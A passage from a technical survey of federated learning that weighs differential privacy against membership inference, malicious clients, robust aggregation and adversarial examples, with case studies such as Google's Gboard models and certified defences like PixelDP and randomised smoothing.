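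Without DP, a simpler attack that flags records with an unusually low loss found 12 of the 13 members at the same false-positive rate, twice as many as Bertoli's attack. At ε = 200, it found none. A federation that had tested only the simpler attack would have concluded that ε = 200 was enough.

### Client models and the combined model

All of these attacks targeted the clients' own models, which the server receives before averaging, and not the combined model that the federation would use. Each client had trained for 100 epochs on a small dataset, so its model had many chances to memorise individual records. Averaging four models would probably dilute some of any memorisation, and secure aggregation would prevent the server from seeing the separate models.

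In another respect, the test was too easy on the defence, because it limited the server to queries, while a real server also holds the weights and can compute gradients. The test therefore gives a rough idea of what a fairly capable server could learn from badly overfitted client models, but little evidence of what an outsider could learn by querying the finished classifier.

It also leaves out attacks on the model's behaviour, such as backdoors. The colluding client only passes on information, so the results cover only membership inference.

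### The loss of accuracy

To measure how the noise affects accuracy, Bertoli simulated 50 rounds of training with one, five or 20 local epochs per round. Without DP, the model reached about 93 per cent accuracy on new soybeans. At ε = 200, it reached 83 to 85 per cent with one or five local epochs and just under 80 per cent with 20. At ε = 10, accuracy ended between 16 and 47 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four colours.

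This drop is much larger than the 11 to 14 percentage points that Naseri and colleagues' four-client models lost with central DP, though the real ε of those models was probably far larger than the stated 5.8. It also shows that NIST's 70 per cent requirement guarantees little, because the requirement applied to training data, and a model can fit its own 50 records without learning anything useful about new ones.

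The teams attacked different models from the simulated ones, so we can't read each column of the table as a single trade-off. Models trained with fewer local epochs would probably have leaked less, with or without noise. The simulation also split the data evenly, and a real federation with non-IID data would probably lose more accuracy. Still, none of the settings combined strong measured protection with a useful model.

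A small federation can improve its trade-off between privacy and accuracy by starting from a model trained on public data, which NIST recommends where such data exists. The model then has less to learn from the private data, though the public data gets no protection.

### Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, was one of the company's first products to use federated learning (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*). Its language models suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank possible corrections. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 of these models, each with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights. In each training round, at least 6,500 phones send updates, out of an estimated 0.8 to 16.6 million phones per language.

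The models have client-level DP. Google could not rely on random sampling to keep ε small, because phones train only when they are idle, charging and on a suitable network. It therefore used the DP-FTRL (follow the regularised leader) algorithm, which limits how often each phone takes part. A timer on the phone makes it wait, for example six days, before joining another round.

DP-FTRL also uses noise more efficiently. The model after any round depends on the sum of all updates so far, so the noise in these running sums matters more than the noise in individual rounds. In the version that Xu and colleagues used, the server groups rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise once to each block. The sum of the first seven rounds combines a block of four, a block of two and a single round, so it includes three additions of noise instead of seven.

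After 2,047 rounds, the running sum contains 11 noise terms. A phone that takes part once can affect up to 11 blocks, so each term's standard deviation must be √11 ≈ 3.3 times what a single round would need. The standard deviation of the total noise is then √11 · √11 = 11 times the single-round level, compared with √2,047 ≈ 45 times if the server added independent noise in every round.

Xu and colleagues also tested the scaling rule directly. They trained models with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54, and again with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The multiplier divided by the number of phones is almost the same in both cases, so the average contains almost the same amount of noise. On more than three language tasks, the final accuracy was similar or slightly better with more phones, although 13 times as much noise masked each phone's contribution.

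### Privacy budgets and typing quality

The budgets in the 2023 report ranged from ε = 4.49 to ε = 13.69, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In live tests with users, five of the models replaced neural networks trained without DP. The share of suggestions that people picked changed by −0.39 to +0.19 per cent, and the accuracy of the suggestions rose by 0.11 to 0.40 per cent.

The new models were also first trained on public web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training in one test. This pretraining may have made up for accuracy lost to noise, so these figures don't isolate the noise's effect on accuracy. For a company deciding whether to switch, however, the relevant comparison is with the existing product, and the loss there was negligible.

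McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, improved the noise further with a method that cancels part of the earlier noise in later rounds. It needs to store only about four noise vectors. The table compares it with Google's earlier methods. Accuracy is the share of next words that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Phones (estimate) | Phones per round, new method | Earlier method: ε / accuracy | New method: ε / accuracy |
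|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 12,000 | 1.32 / 13.8% | 0.98 / 14.0% |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 6,500 | 9.29 / 5.8% | 3.93 / 5.9% |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 6,500 | 4.82 / 14.1% | 3.46 / 14.0% |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 6,000 | 11.27 / 13.6% | 8.19 / 13.7% |

The number of phones strongly affects the privacy guarantee, even among Google's own models. In Brazil, no phone joined more than two of the 2,000 rounds, but in Portugal a phone could join six of only 320, so the same approach gave a much weaker guarantee. The Portuguese model still protects each phone's entire contribution at ε = 8.19 and remains useful, whereas protecting only single records at ε = 10 ruined the simulated soybean models.

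By May 2025, Google had replaced all of its keyboard's older federated language models with differentially private ones. Pre-training on web data helped make this possible, according to Google Research's *Synthetic and federated*.

### Moving the training to secure hardware

In the system Google described in September 2026, phones now upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates, and a server trains the model inside trusted execution environments. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt the data, so outsiders can check how the noise is added. Federated learning was originally meant to keep raw data on the phone, whereas here the data leaves it in encrypted form.

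The change reduces the noise needed for a given privacy budget because the server can plan when to use each phone's data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* compares the two systems on an English model after 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each. Under the old system, one phone could take part eight times, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. Under the new one, it took part at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The noise multiplier for the same privacy budget fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

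Google measures these budgets in zCDP, a scale suited to Gaussian noise on which smaller values also mean more privacy. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model with a zCDP of 0.215 did as well on the main typing measures as the existing model at 0.641. By the conversions in the earlier reports, the privacy budget fell from about ε = 7.5 to about 4. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

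The old system also left out many people. For a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available over 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed, mostly those that were available often or at unpopular times. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it.

### Testing what the models reveal

The keyboard reports give privacy budgets and typing measures but include no attacks on the deployed models. Xu and colleagues mention a 2020 study in which Google researchers tested a production model for memorisation and found that it kept users' data private, though the model had no formal privacy guarantee.

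Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, developed a test that fits into a single training run. This matters because older audits retrain a model a thousand times or more, and federated training can take weeks. The test uses canaries, fake clients whose only purpose is to reveal how much the model remembers:

1. Each canary i picks a random direction c_i in the space of the model's weights. Whenever it takes part, it sends an update in that direction, as long as clipping allows.
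2. After training, the auditor computes the cosine of the angle between c_i and the final weights θ:

   g_i = ⟨c_i, θ⟩ / ‖θ‖

3. For a random direction that nobody used in training, this cosine follows almost exactly a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. With 4.1 million weights, the standard deviation is only about 0.0005, so even a faint trace of a canary stands out.
4. The auditor fits a normal distribution to the canaries' cosines and calculates the ε that corresponds to how well an attacker could tell the two distributions apart.

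They tried this on a model that predicts words in posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. Training involved 1,000 canaries and 341,000 real clients, with 167 real clients per round and each taking part once. In a second version of the test, the auditor could see every round's combined update.

| Noise multiplier | Formal ε | Estimated ε, all updates visible | Estimated ε, final model only |
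|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | none | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 89 | 1.18 |
| 0.23 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

An attacker who sees only the final model learns far less than the formal ε allows, which may explain why a little noise so often defeats practical attacks. But hospitals that take part in every round can compare successive versions of the shared model, so the second-to-last column is the safer guide to what they could learn. At low noise, a hospital that attacked this way could identify participants almost perfectly.

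Andrew and colleagues stress that their estimate isn't a formal bound, and a better attack might find more leakage. One of their estimates, 382, exceeds the formal limit of 300. CANIFE, an earlier federated audit, seems to underestimate leakage. It estimated ε = 0.88 for a small image model, but a direct attack on that model showed leakage of about 1.8. Andrew and colleagues' method gave 6.8 for the same model, and the formal value was 34.5.

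The experiment also shows how noise reduces accuracy in a mid-sized federation. With 167 clients per round, a noise multiplier of 0.23 reduced the model's accuracy from 25.3 to 20.6 per cent, and the formal guarantee was still weak, at about ε = 29. Andrew and colleagues designed the audit for production systems and suggest replacing a small fraction of real phones' updates with canaries, but they tested it only on public datasets.

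### Malicious phones

Google's threat model considers malicious phones only as a danger to other people's privacy. The 2023 guarantee assumes that the server is honest and adds the noise correctly. It covers every phone that follows the protocol, even if other phones don't. Xu and colleagues didn't test backdoors.

In principle, the same noise limits what a malicious phone can do to the model. At ε = 0.98, the value for the Brazilian model, one phone could multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.7, but ten cooperating phones could multiply it by up to about 18,000. At ε = 8.19, a single phone could multiply it by up to about 3,600. The formal limit therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker with many phones, even in one of the largest federations in the world.

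In the 2023 system, a modified phone could skip both the clipping and the timer, so even the limit for one phone wasn't guaranteed. The new system should prevent this, because the trusted program computes the updates and decides how often to use each phone's data. An attacker could still upload misleading text but couldn't send an oversized update.

Dilution among thousands of phones probably protects the keyboard more than the guarantee does. When 1,000 fake clients, the canaries, sent random updates of the maximum length, the Stack Overflow model's accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. This is weak evidence that stray updates matter little for ordinary accuracy. It is less reassuring about backdoors, because a backdoor's updates all push in the same direction and it can work without affecting ordinary accuracy.

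## When clients add the noise or the server also filters updates

In local DP, clients clip and add noise themselves, so they don't have to trust the server. However, a malicious client can skip either step.

Honest clients still keep their privacy guarantee, even if every other client and the server are malicious, as Stevens, Skalka and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*. An honest hospital's update already satisfies the DP inequality when the hospital sends it, and anything that the server and the other hospitals compute from it is post-processing.

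The limit on malicious clients no longer holds when clients add the noise. It requires every attacker's update to have a length of at most c, but an attacker who skips clipping can send an update of any length. In Naseri and colleagues' experiments, such attackers were more successful against local DP than against no defence.

The server could clip the updates again when they arrive, but the limit would have to allow for the noise that honest clients add. With a million weights and a noise multiplier of z = 1, this noise has a length of about 1,000c. A limit loose enough for honest updates would also let through a malicious update of that length that points entirely towards a backdoor.

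### How far a few clients can distort a result

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) analyses this weakness formally. Its simplest case is randomised response, a method for surveys with sensitive questions. Suppose 10,000 phones report whether their owners have a certain illness. Each phone sends the true answer with 55 per cent probability and the opposite answer otherwise, which gives local DP with ε ≈ 0.2. About 45 per cent of phones send "yes" if nobody is ill, and about 55 per cent do if everyone is. To estimate the true percentage of owners who are ill, the server subtracts 45 from the percentage of "yes" answers and multiplies by ten.

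Suppose 100 of the phones, all with healthy owners, try to raise the estimate. If they lie about the illness but follow the protocol, each phone's chance of sending "yes" goes up from 45 to 55 per cent, and the estimate rises by 1 percentage point. If they skip the protocol and always send "yes", the estimate rises by 5.5 points. Stronger privacy increases the effect of always sending "yes", because the server has to multiply a weaker signal by a larger number.

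Cheu and colleagues prove that no local protocol in which each client sends a single message can avoid the problem. With m malicious clients among n, the extra error is at least of the order of

m / (ε · n)

whereas lying about the input alone changes the correct answer by about m/n. This bound also applies to averaging gradients, where a share of malicious clients proportional to ε is enough to make the result useless. Some tasks are even more fragile. For estimating how often people use each of d words, the share is roughly ε/√d, so at ε = 0.5 and with 10,000 words, about 0.5 per cent of clients would be enough, ignoring constants and logarithms.

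The theorems don't cover training over many rounds, and they concern error in general, not backdoors specifically. But each round of federated training involves an averaging problem of this kind. Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that clients run the correct software, or using cryptography to get the effect of central DP without a trusted server.

### Sharing the noise under secure aggregation

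Secure aggregation makes the second option possible if each client adds a small share of the noise. Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so clients round their updates and draw their noise from a discrete Gaussian. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) shows that the sum of these shares is extremely close to a discrete Gaussian in relevant settings.

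When clients add the noise, honest clients depend on one another for their privacy. If n clients should each add noise with variance σ²/n, but a fraction β adds none, the total noise has variance (1 − β)σ². The noise multiplier is proportional to the standard deviation, so it is multiplied by √(1 − β). One dishonest hospital among five reduces it to 89 per cent of its intended value. A hospital that adds its share of the noise but later reveals it to the server has the same effect.

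Clients can compensate by all adding more noise from the start. The last column shows how much larger the standard deviation of each client's noise has to be.

| Malicious share β | Noise multiplier that remains | Extra noise to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 5% |
| 20% | 89% | 12% |
| 50% | 71% | 41% |

Stevens and colleagues instead assume that at least half of the clients are honest, and state the weaker guarantee that still holds if the other half adds no noise.

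Phones also fail to deliver their noise by accident, when they lose their connection or run out of battery. *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy* (Jiang, Wang and Chen, 2022) simulated this with 100 clients, 16 per round, using records of when real phones were available. Training runs with a planned budget of ε = 6 ended at ε = 8.6 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 7.9 on CIFAR-100. Planning for a 50 per cent dropout rate worked well on CIFAR-10 but noticeably reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100.

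The server could add the missing noise, but clients who don't trust it can't rely on that. Jiang and colleagues instead have clients add too much noise, and the server then removes the excess. Suppose five hospitals need a total variance of 1 and want to tolerate one dropout. Each adds noise with a variance of 1/4, made up of two parts with variances 1/5 and 1/20. If one hospital drops out, the other four have added a total variance of exactly 1. If all five stay, each sends the server the random seed that generated its smaller part, which takes about 20 bytes. The server regenerates these parts and subtracts them, which leaves 5 × 1/5 = 1.

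The method works for dropouts because the server knows which clients left. But extra noise added to guard against malicious clients has to stay in the model, since nobody knows which clients withheld their shares.

### Why clients need to prove that they clipped

A malicious client can do more damage by sending a very long update than by leaving out noise. If four hospitals send updates of length 1 and a fifth sends one of length 1,000, the sum is almost entirely the fifth hospital's. The server could clip the sum, but that would change only its length, so the attacker would still determine its direction.

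Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so each client would have to prove that its own is within the limit. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing anything else about the update. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) mentions an earlier system that verifies the size of every message and another that combines zero-knowledge proofs with secure aggregation. It describes the second system's tools as computationally intensive.

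The noise makes these proofs harder to design. With 100 clients, a million weights and z = 1, one client's share of the noise has a length of about 100c. A proof about the noisy update would have to allow updates of about this length, and an attacker could use all of that length for a backdoor. The proof should therefore cover the update before the client adds noise. It should also show that the client drew the noise at random, or an attacker could pass off a malicious update as noise. With both checks, the limit on malicious clients would hold much as it does with a trusted server.

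### Why noise weakens robust aggregation

If the server can see individual updates, it could instead filter out malicious ones with a robust aggregation rule such as Krum or Trimmed Mean. These rules work best when honest updates lie close together, but the noise that clients add spreads them apart.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, were the first to study this conflict theoretically. ("Byzantine" clients are ones that may send anything at all.) In their setting, each client computes a gradient on a batch of b records and adds noise for record-level DP. The standard condition for a robust rule to work is then

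√(V + d · s²) / ‖g‖ ≤ k

where V is the variance of the honest gradients, d is the number of weights, s is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, and g is the true gradient. The constant k depends on the rule and on the share of malicious clients. The noise has

s = 2c · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (b · ε)

where c is the largest possible length of a gradient and ε is the budget for one step. The total length of the noise therefore grows with √d and shrinks with the batch size.

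For example, minimum diameter averaging keeps the n − f updates that lie closest together, where f is the number of malicious clients. With 11 clients, five of them malicious, k is about 0.42. For a model with only 69 weights, at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise is 3.5c long with batches of 50 records and 0.35c long with batches of 500. The true gradient is at most c long, so the condition must fail with batches of 50 but can hold with batches of 500.

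Guerraoui and colleagues trained a model of this size to recognise phishing websites. Batches of ten records were enough without noise or attackers, and batches of 50 were enough with either DP or robust aggregation alone, but combining the two worked well only with batches of 500. They estimate that an image network with 25.6 million weights would need batches of more than 5,000. This figure is the square root of the number of weights, so the real requirement could be much higher.

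Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, point out that the underlying definition of robustness is stricter than necessary, so a rule that fails the condition may still work. They prove instead that any method that combines robustness with record-level DP against a curious server has an error of at least about

d / (ε² n m²) + (f/n) · 1 / (ε² m²) + (f/n) · G²

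where each of n clients holds m records and G measures how much the clients' data differ. The first term is the cost of privacy and the third is the cost of robustness. The second is the extra cost of having both. It is smaller than the first by a factor of d/f, which is a million for a model with a million weights and one attacker.

The conflict therefore need not be severe if the server uses a suitable rule. With a median, the second term could be d times as large. Allouah and colleagues' rule, SMEA, measures how much each possible group of n − f updates varies along its most variable direction, then averages the group with the smallest value. This suits noisy updates because the noise spreads over all directions, while an attack has to push in a particular one. The number of groups to compare grows quickly, from five when one of five hospitals is an attacker to about 17 trillion when ten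 of 100 clients are.

### Better combinations in 2025 and 2026

CAFCOR (Allouah et al., 2025) replaces this search with a fast filter that repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variation and gives less weight to the updates responsible for it. It also needs less noise than local DP, because most of the noise cancels between pairs of clients, like the masks in secure aggregation. Each client adds only a little independent noise. The server sees individual updates and can filter them, but it can't remove the shared noise unless one client in the pair reveals the secret seed that generated it.

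Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, return to a trusted server, which in their method, ByzULDP, applies Trimmed Mean to the clipped updates before adding noise. The noise therefore can't affect that round's filtering. The amount of noise depends on how far one honest client can move the filtered result. With a quarter of clients malicious, their bound on this distance is about 2.2 times the value for a plain average, and it doesn't grow with the number of weights. The server also blends each update with the previous round's noisy result, which reduces any one client's influence and therefore the noise required.

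The table compares the error that client-level DP causes in each approach for simple (strongly convex) training problems, ignoring constants. The last column shows the error with 100 clients and ten attackers, scaled so that central DP without attackers equals 1.

| Approach | Error from DP | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Central DP, no attackers | d / (n²ε²) | 1 |
| ByzULDP: Trimmed Mean, then noise | (1 + f/n) · d / (n²ε²) | 1.1 |
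| CAFCOR | (f + 1) · d / (n²ε²) | 11 |
| Local DP, no attackers | d / (nε²) | 100 |
| CAFCOR's noise, then Trimmed Mean | f · d / (nε²) | 1,000 |

Trimmed Mean does very well before the noise is added but very badly afterwards. These are theoretical limits on the error, so a real training run may do better.

In experiments with 100 clients, five of them malicious, CAFCOR reached 83 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, the same as central DP without attackers. Local DP barely exceeded 30 per cent. But the privacy budgets ranged from ε = 26 to ε = 40, where the formal guarantee offers practically no protection. When the malicious clients revealed their seeds to the server, CAFCOR needed more noise for the same budget, and accuracy on digits fell by 8 percentage points.

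Xiang and colleagues tested 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, on images of digits and clothing, and found that Trimmed Mean with ByzULDP beat CAFCOR and several other rules across a range of privacy budgets. Both studies used attacks meant to reduce the model's overall accuracy, so neither shows how well these methods stop a backdoor.

Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, present an algorithm that combines local DP with robust aggregation, and a proof that doesn't assume gradients never exceed a fixed length. Most earlier proofs make this assumption, which is false even for some very simple problems. The researchers tested their algorithm only on handwritten digits.

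Simply combining DP noise with robust aggregation can still fail. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) proposes such a combination for banks and hospitals. With a quarter of the clients malicious, robust aggregation alone reached 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent without an attack. Adding DP noise lowered this to about 65 per cent, no better than plain averaging under the same attack. This is probably because the noise disturbed the order of the values that Trimmed Mean sorts. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that DP noise can also hide malicious updates from filters.

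### Whether a filter protects other clients' data

A filter might also protect privacy by itself if attackers have to send unusual updates to learn about other clients. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks*, using a rule called InferGuard. The attacker is a client that has no images of a certain class and wants to see what they look like. It uses the shared model to guide the training of a generator that produces such images, and sends crafted updates that make the model reveal more.

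InferGuard has three steps:

1. The server computes the median of all updates for each weight, which gives a median update g_med.
2. It accepts client i's update g_i only if ‖g_i − g_med‖ ≤ λ · ‖g_med‖, where λ was between 1.2 and 3 in the experiments.
3. It averages the accepted updates.

The main tests used ten clients, one of them malicious. On handwritten digits, the attacker tried to reconstruct the digit 3. On a standard measure of image similarity, where identical images score 1, the attacker's images scored 0.53 under plain averaging and 0.22 under InferGuard. The best of the other defences reduced the score to 0.40. However, when the attacker kept its model close to the shared one to avoid rejection, its images scored 0.48 under InferGuard and 0.50 under plain averaging, so InferGuard gave almost no protection against this attack.

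InferGuard did less against membership inference. On location data, the attacker had to say which of 300 records the other nine clients had trained on. It was right 70 per cent of the time under plain averaging and 61 per cent with InferGuard. That difference is probably real even with so few records, but two other robust rules cut the attacker's accuracy to 63 per cent, and InferGuard's lead over them could easily be chance.

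Even a larger drop would not guarantee membership privacy, because the filter restricts what an attacker can send without limiting what honest updates reveal. A curious hospital that trains normally and sends ordinary updates can pass the filter and still receive the shared model in every round. InferGuard also adds no randomness, so it can't satisfy differential privacy.

Some robust rules may expose more than plain averaging does. Under Krum, each broadcast reveals one client's update to all the others without averaging it with theirs.

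## Whether private training also stops adversarial examples

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a model can change when one unit of its training data changes. An evasion attack changes only the input to the trained model, so the DP guarantee doesn't cover it. DP training may still make a model easier or harder to fool in practice.

### A perfectly private classifier that is easy to fool

Suppose a server flips a coin for each of an X-ray's 10,000 pixels before training starts, and gives pixel j a weight a_j of +1 or −1. The classifier computes

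s(x) = Σ_j a_j · x_j

and outputs "pneumonia" if the score is above zero and "healthy" otherwise. No patient's record has any effect on it, so it satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and because the signs are random, most X-rays score within about 100 of zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255 can move the score by up to 10,000 · 8/255 ≈ 314, which is enough to flip almost any answer.

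A classifier that always outputs "healthy" is just as private, and no change to an X-ray can change its output. Neither classifier would be useful to a doctor, but together they show that a perfectly private classifier can be completely robust or not robust at all.

The post-processing property of differential privacy doesn't prevent adversarial examples either. It ensures that the model's answer to an altered X-ray reveals no more about the training patients than the privacy guarantee allows, but the answer can still be wrong.

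### PixelDP

The mathematics of DP can limit evasion if the noise goes into the prediction. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treat an image as the dataset and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds random noise to the image or to the output of an early layer, so the network's scores become random. The noise is large enough that, for every change v of length at most L and every set S of possible outputs,

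P[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(x + v) ∈ S] + δ

where A(x) is the list of class scores for image x. The length of v is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

PixelDP averages each class's score over the noise and picks the class with the highest average. Let F_A be the average for the top class and F_B that for the runner-up. The inequality implies that an attack of length L can lower the first to no less than (F_A − δ) / e^ε and raise the second to no more than e^ε · F_B + δ. The top class stays on top if

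F_A > e^(2ε) · F_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ

When δ = 0, this is the same condition that Xie and colleagues use to certify a prediction against one malicious client, except that the image changes instead of the client's data.

Lecuyer and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 in most of their experiments. If the average scores for an X-ray are 95 per cent for "pneumonia" and 5 per cent for "healthy", an attack can at most lower "pneumonia" to 33.1 per cent and raise "healthy" to 18.6 per cent. "Pneumonia" still scores higher, so PixelDP certifies the prediction. With scores of 80 and 20 per cent, the limits are 27.6 and 59.4 per cent, so PixelDP cannot certify the prediction. With two classes and these settings, the top score must be above about 90 per cent for certification.

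A δ of 0.05 would be far too large to protect patients' records, but it does little harm here. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so δ can shift an average score by at most 5 percentage points, and the certificate already accounts for that shift.

A PixelDP network can't calculate the averages exactly, so it classifies the same image many times, with fresh noise each time. About 300 runs were typically enough for a certificate and took 42 times as long as one run. Each training step took only 1.5 per cent longer, whereas adversarial training with ten PGD steps multiplies the computation by 11.

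On CIFAR-10, a network built for L = 0.1 had a clean accuracy of 87.0 per cent, compared with 95.5 per cent without the noise. Its certified accuracy was about 60 per cent for changes of length up to 0.1. That length is small compared with the 1.74 produced by altering every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual limit in adversarial training. PixelDP also resisted real attacks well beyond its certified range. It did about as well as an adversarially trained model against attacks that limited the total length of the change, but worse against attacks that limited the change to each pixel. At a per-pixel limit of 0.06, it scored zero, while the adversarially trained model scored 22 per cent.

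PixelDP does not protect the privacy of the training data. A hospital federation that wanted both kinds of protection would need to add noise during training to protect patients' privacy, and separate noise at prediction time to obtain the robustness certificates.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a later method that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ directly to the input and averages the classifier's outputs:

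g(x) = E[f(x + η)], where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

If the top class has an average probability of p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change shorter than

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the prediction. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 95 and 5 per cent, it gives 1.645 and −1.645, so R = 1.645σ. With σ = 0.25, the certificate covers changes of length 0.41. PixelDP needs about as much noise on the image to cover changes of length 0.1 at the settings above, so the newer formula gets much more out of the same noise.

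The formula holds for any classifier f, so the certificate is valid however the federation trained the model, even if malicious clients took part. It also covers white-box attackers, because it applies to every change up to the certified size, including the best one they could compute. With PixelDP, the certificate is independent of training only if the noise is added to the image itself. If the noise is added after a layer, that layer must not amplify changes to the image, and someone would have to check its weights to confirm this.

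However, a certificate only guarantees that small changes to the input don't alter the answer, which may already be wrong. If a backdoored classifier confidently labels an X-ray containing a white square as "healthy" despite the noise, the method will certify that wrong answer.

Training still determines how large the certificates are, because the classifier has to give confident, correct answers on noisy images. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise, certified accuracy was close to zero.

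### Smoothing in federated learning

*Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) introduced smoothing to federated learning and combined it with adversarial training. In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues used a simpler method in which clients randomly alter their training images. They tested pixel noise as well as random rotations and shifts, which give certificates against rotated and shifted images.

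The experiments divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 4, 10 or 20 clients and ran for 45 rounds, with two local epochs per round. With four clients, each had enough data to train a robust model alone. With 10 or 20, federated averaging improved certified robustness to rotation by more than 20 per cent compared with local training. The best and worst clients also differed much more when each trained alone.

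In another experiment, ten clients trained a shared model on unaltered images, and each then briefly fine-tuned it on its own images with random alterations. For small alterations, the fine-tuned models were much more robust than models that clients had trained alone on altered images from the start. For larger alterations, the two kinds of model were about equally robust with ten clients, but the fine-tuned models were clearly more robust with 100. A federation could therefore run its usual training and have clients fine-tune for robustness afterwards, with no extra rounds.

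Alfarra and colleagues also tried models that stayed partly local during training. The least personalised ones were usually best, and certified robustness fell as local models diverged from the shared one. Kim and colleagues found that personalised models resist other clients' attacks, which is consistent with this because their attackers used a different copy of the model, while a certificate has to hold against an attacker with the exact weights.

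All these clients had similar data. Skewed data reduces confidence and accuracy in ordinary federated training, so it would probably also make certificates smaller.

### Models trained with DP may be easier to fool

Noise in training affects how the finished model responds to attacks, but it gives no certificate against evasion. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, 2020) trained a small network on handwritten digits with and without record-level DP. The DP training used a clipping threshold of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1.3, which gave ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. They ran 40-step PGD attacks on images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

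| Test images | Ordinary training | DP training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| PGD, r = 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| PGD, r = 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| PGD, r = 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Changed brightness | 96.7% | 27.6% |
| Simulated fog | 91.6% | 27.0% |

DP training lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on unaltered digits but by almost 20 under the weakest PGD attack. The brightness and fog results involve no attacker, and would be a concern for a federation in which one hospital's scanner produces brighter or hazier images than the others.

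Tursynbek and colleagues found that after DP training, the boundary between classes was closer to the data. The average change per pixel needed to cross it fell from 0.154 to 0.131. It was also more sharply curved, which usually makes a model easier to fool. More noise made the model less robust, and so did tighter clipping with the noise held constant. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) attributes the effect to slower convergence, which leaves the boundaries less smooth.

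*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives an upper limit on a model's loss under attack and shows that DP noise adds a term to this limit that grows with the square root of the number of training steps. This is only weak theoretical support for the claim that DP noise increases the loss under attack, because a higher upper limit doesn't prove that the actual loss is higher.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) tested a broad range of attacks and also found that DP models were less robust. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites an example from this work in which DP raised an attack's success rate from 19 to 95 per cent. It calls the attack membership inference, probably by mistake, since the passage is about adversarial examples.

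Boenisch and colleagues also found that badly chosen DP settings can cause gradient masking, where PGD fails only because the model's gradients are useless to an attacker. Zizzo and colleagues' malicious clients deliberately created the same false robustness when they attacked Krum.

### Why another study found the opposite

*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu, 2022) reports that DP models can be more robust than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a DP model with ε = 2 reached 90 per cent accuracy on clean images, 72 per cent under attacks that changed the image by an L2 distance of up to 0.5, and 69 per cent under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 4/255. The two accuracies under attack were 9 and 16 percentage points higher, respectively, than those of comparable models without DP.

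Bu finds that the training settings, pre-training on public data and the choice of DP optimiser all matter. Pre-training probably explains much of the disagreement. Tursynbek and colleagues' digit network had to learn everything from noisy gradients, while Bu's model started from SimCLRv2, a large network that had already learned general visual features. DP training then needed to change much less, so the noise was less likely to distort the decision boundaries. The two studies also used different images and attack sizes, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

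The attacks may also have been too weak. If DP added 16 points, the ordinary model scored about 53 per cent with changes of 4/255, which is surprisingly high for a model with no adversarial training. In *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and colleagues, 2025), undefended CIFAR-10 models scored 24 per cent against PGD with changes of about 2.5/255 and 9 per cent with changes of about 8/255. Either the pre-trained features were unusually robust or the attack missed many adversarial examples. Running an attack that doesn't use gradients on both of Bu's models would help to show which.

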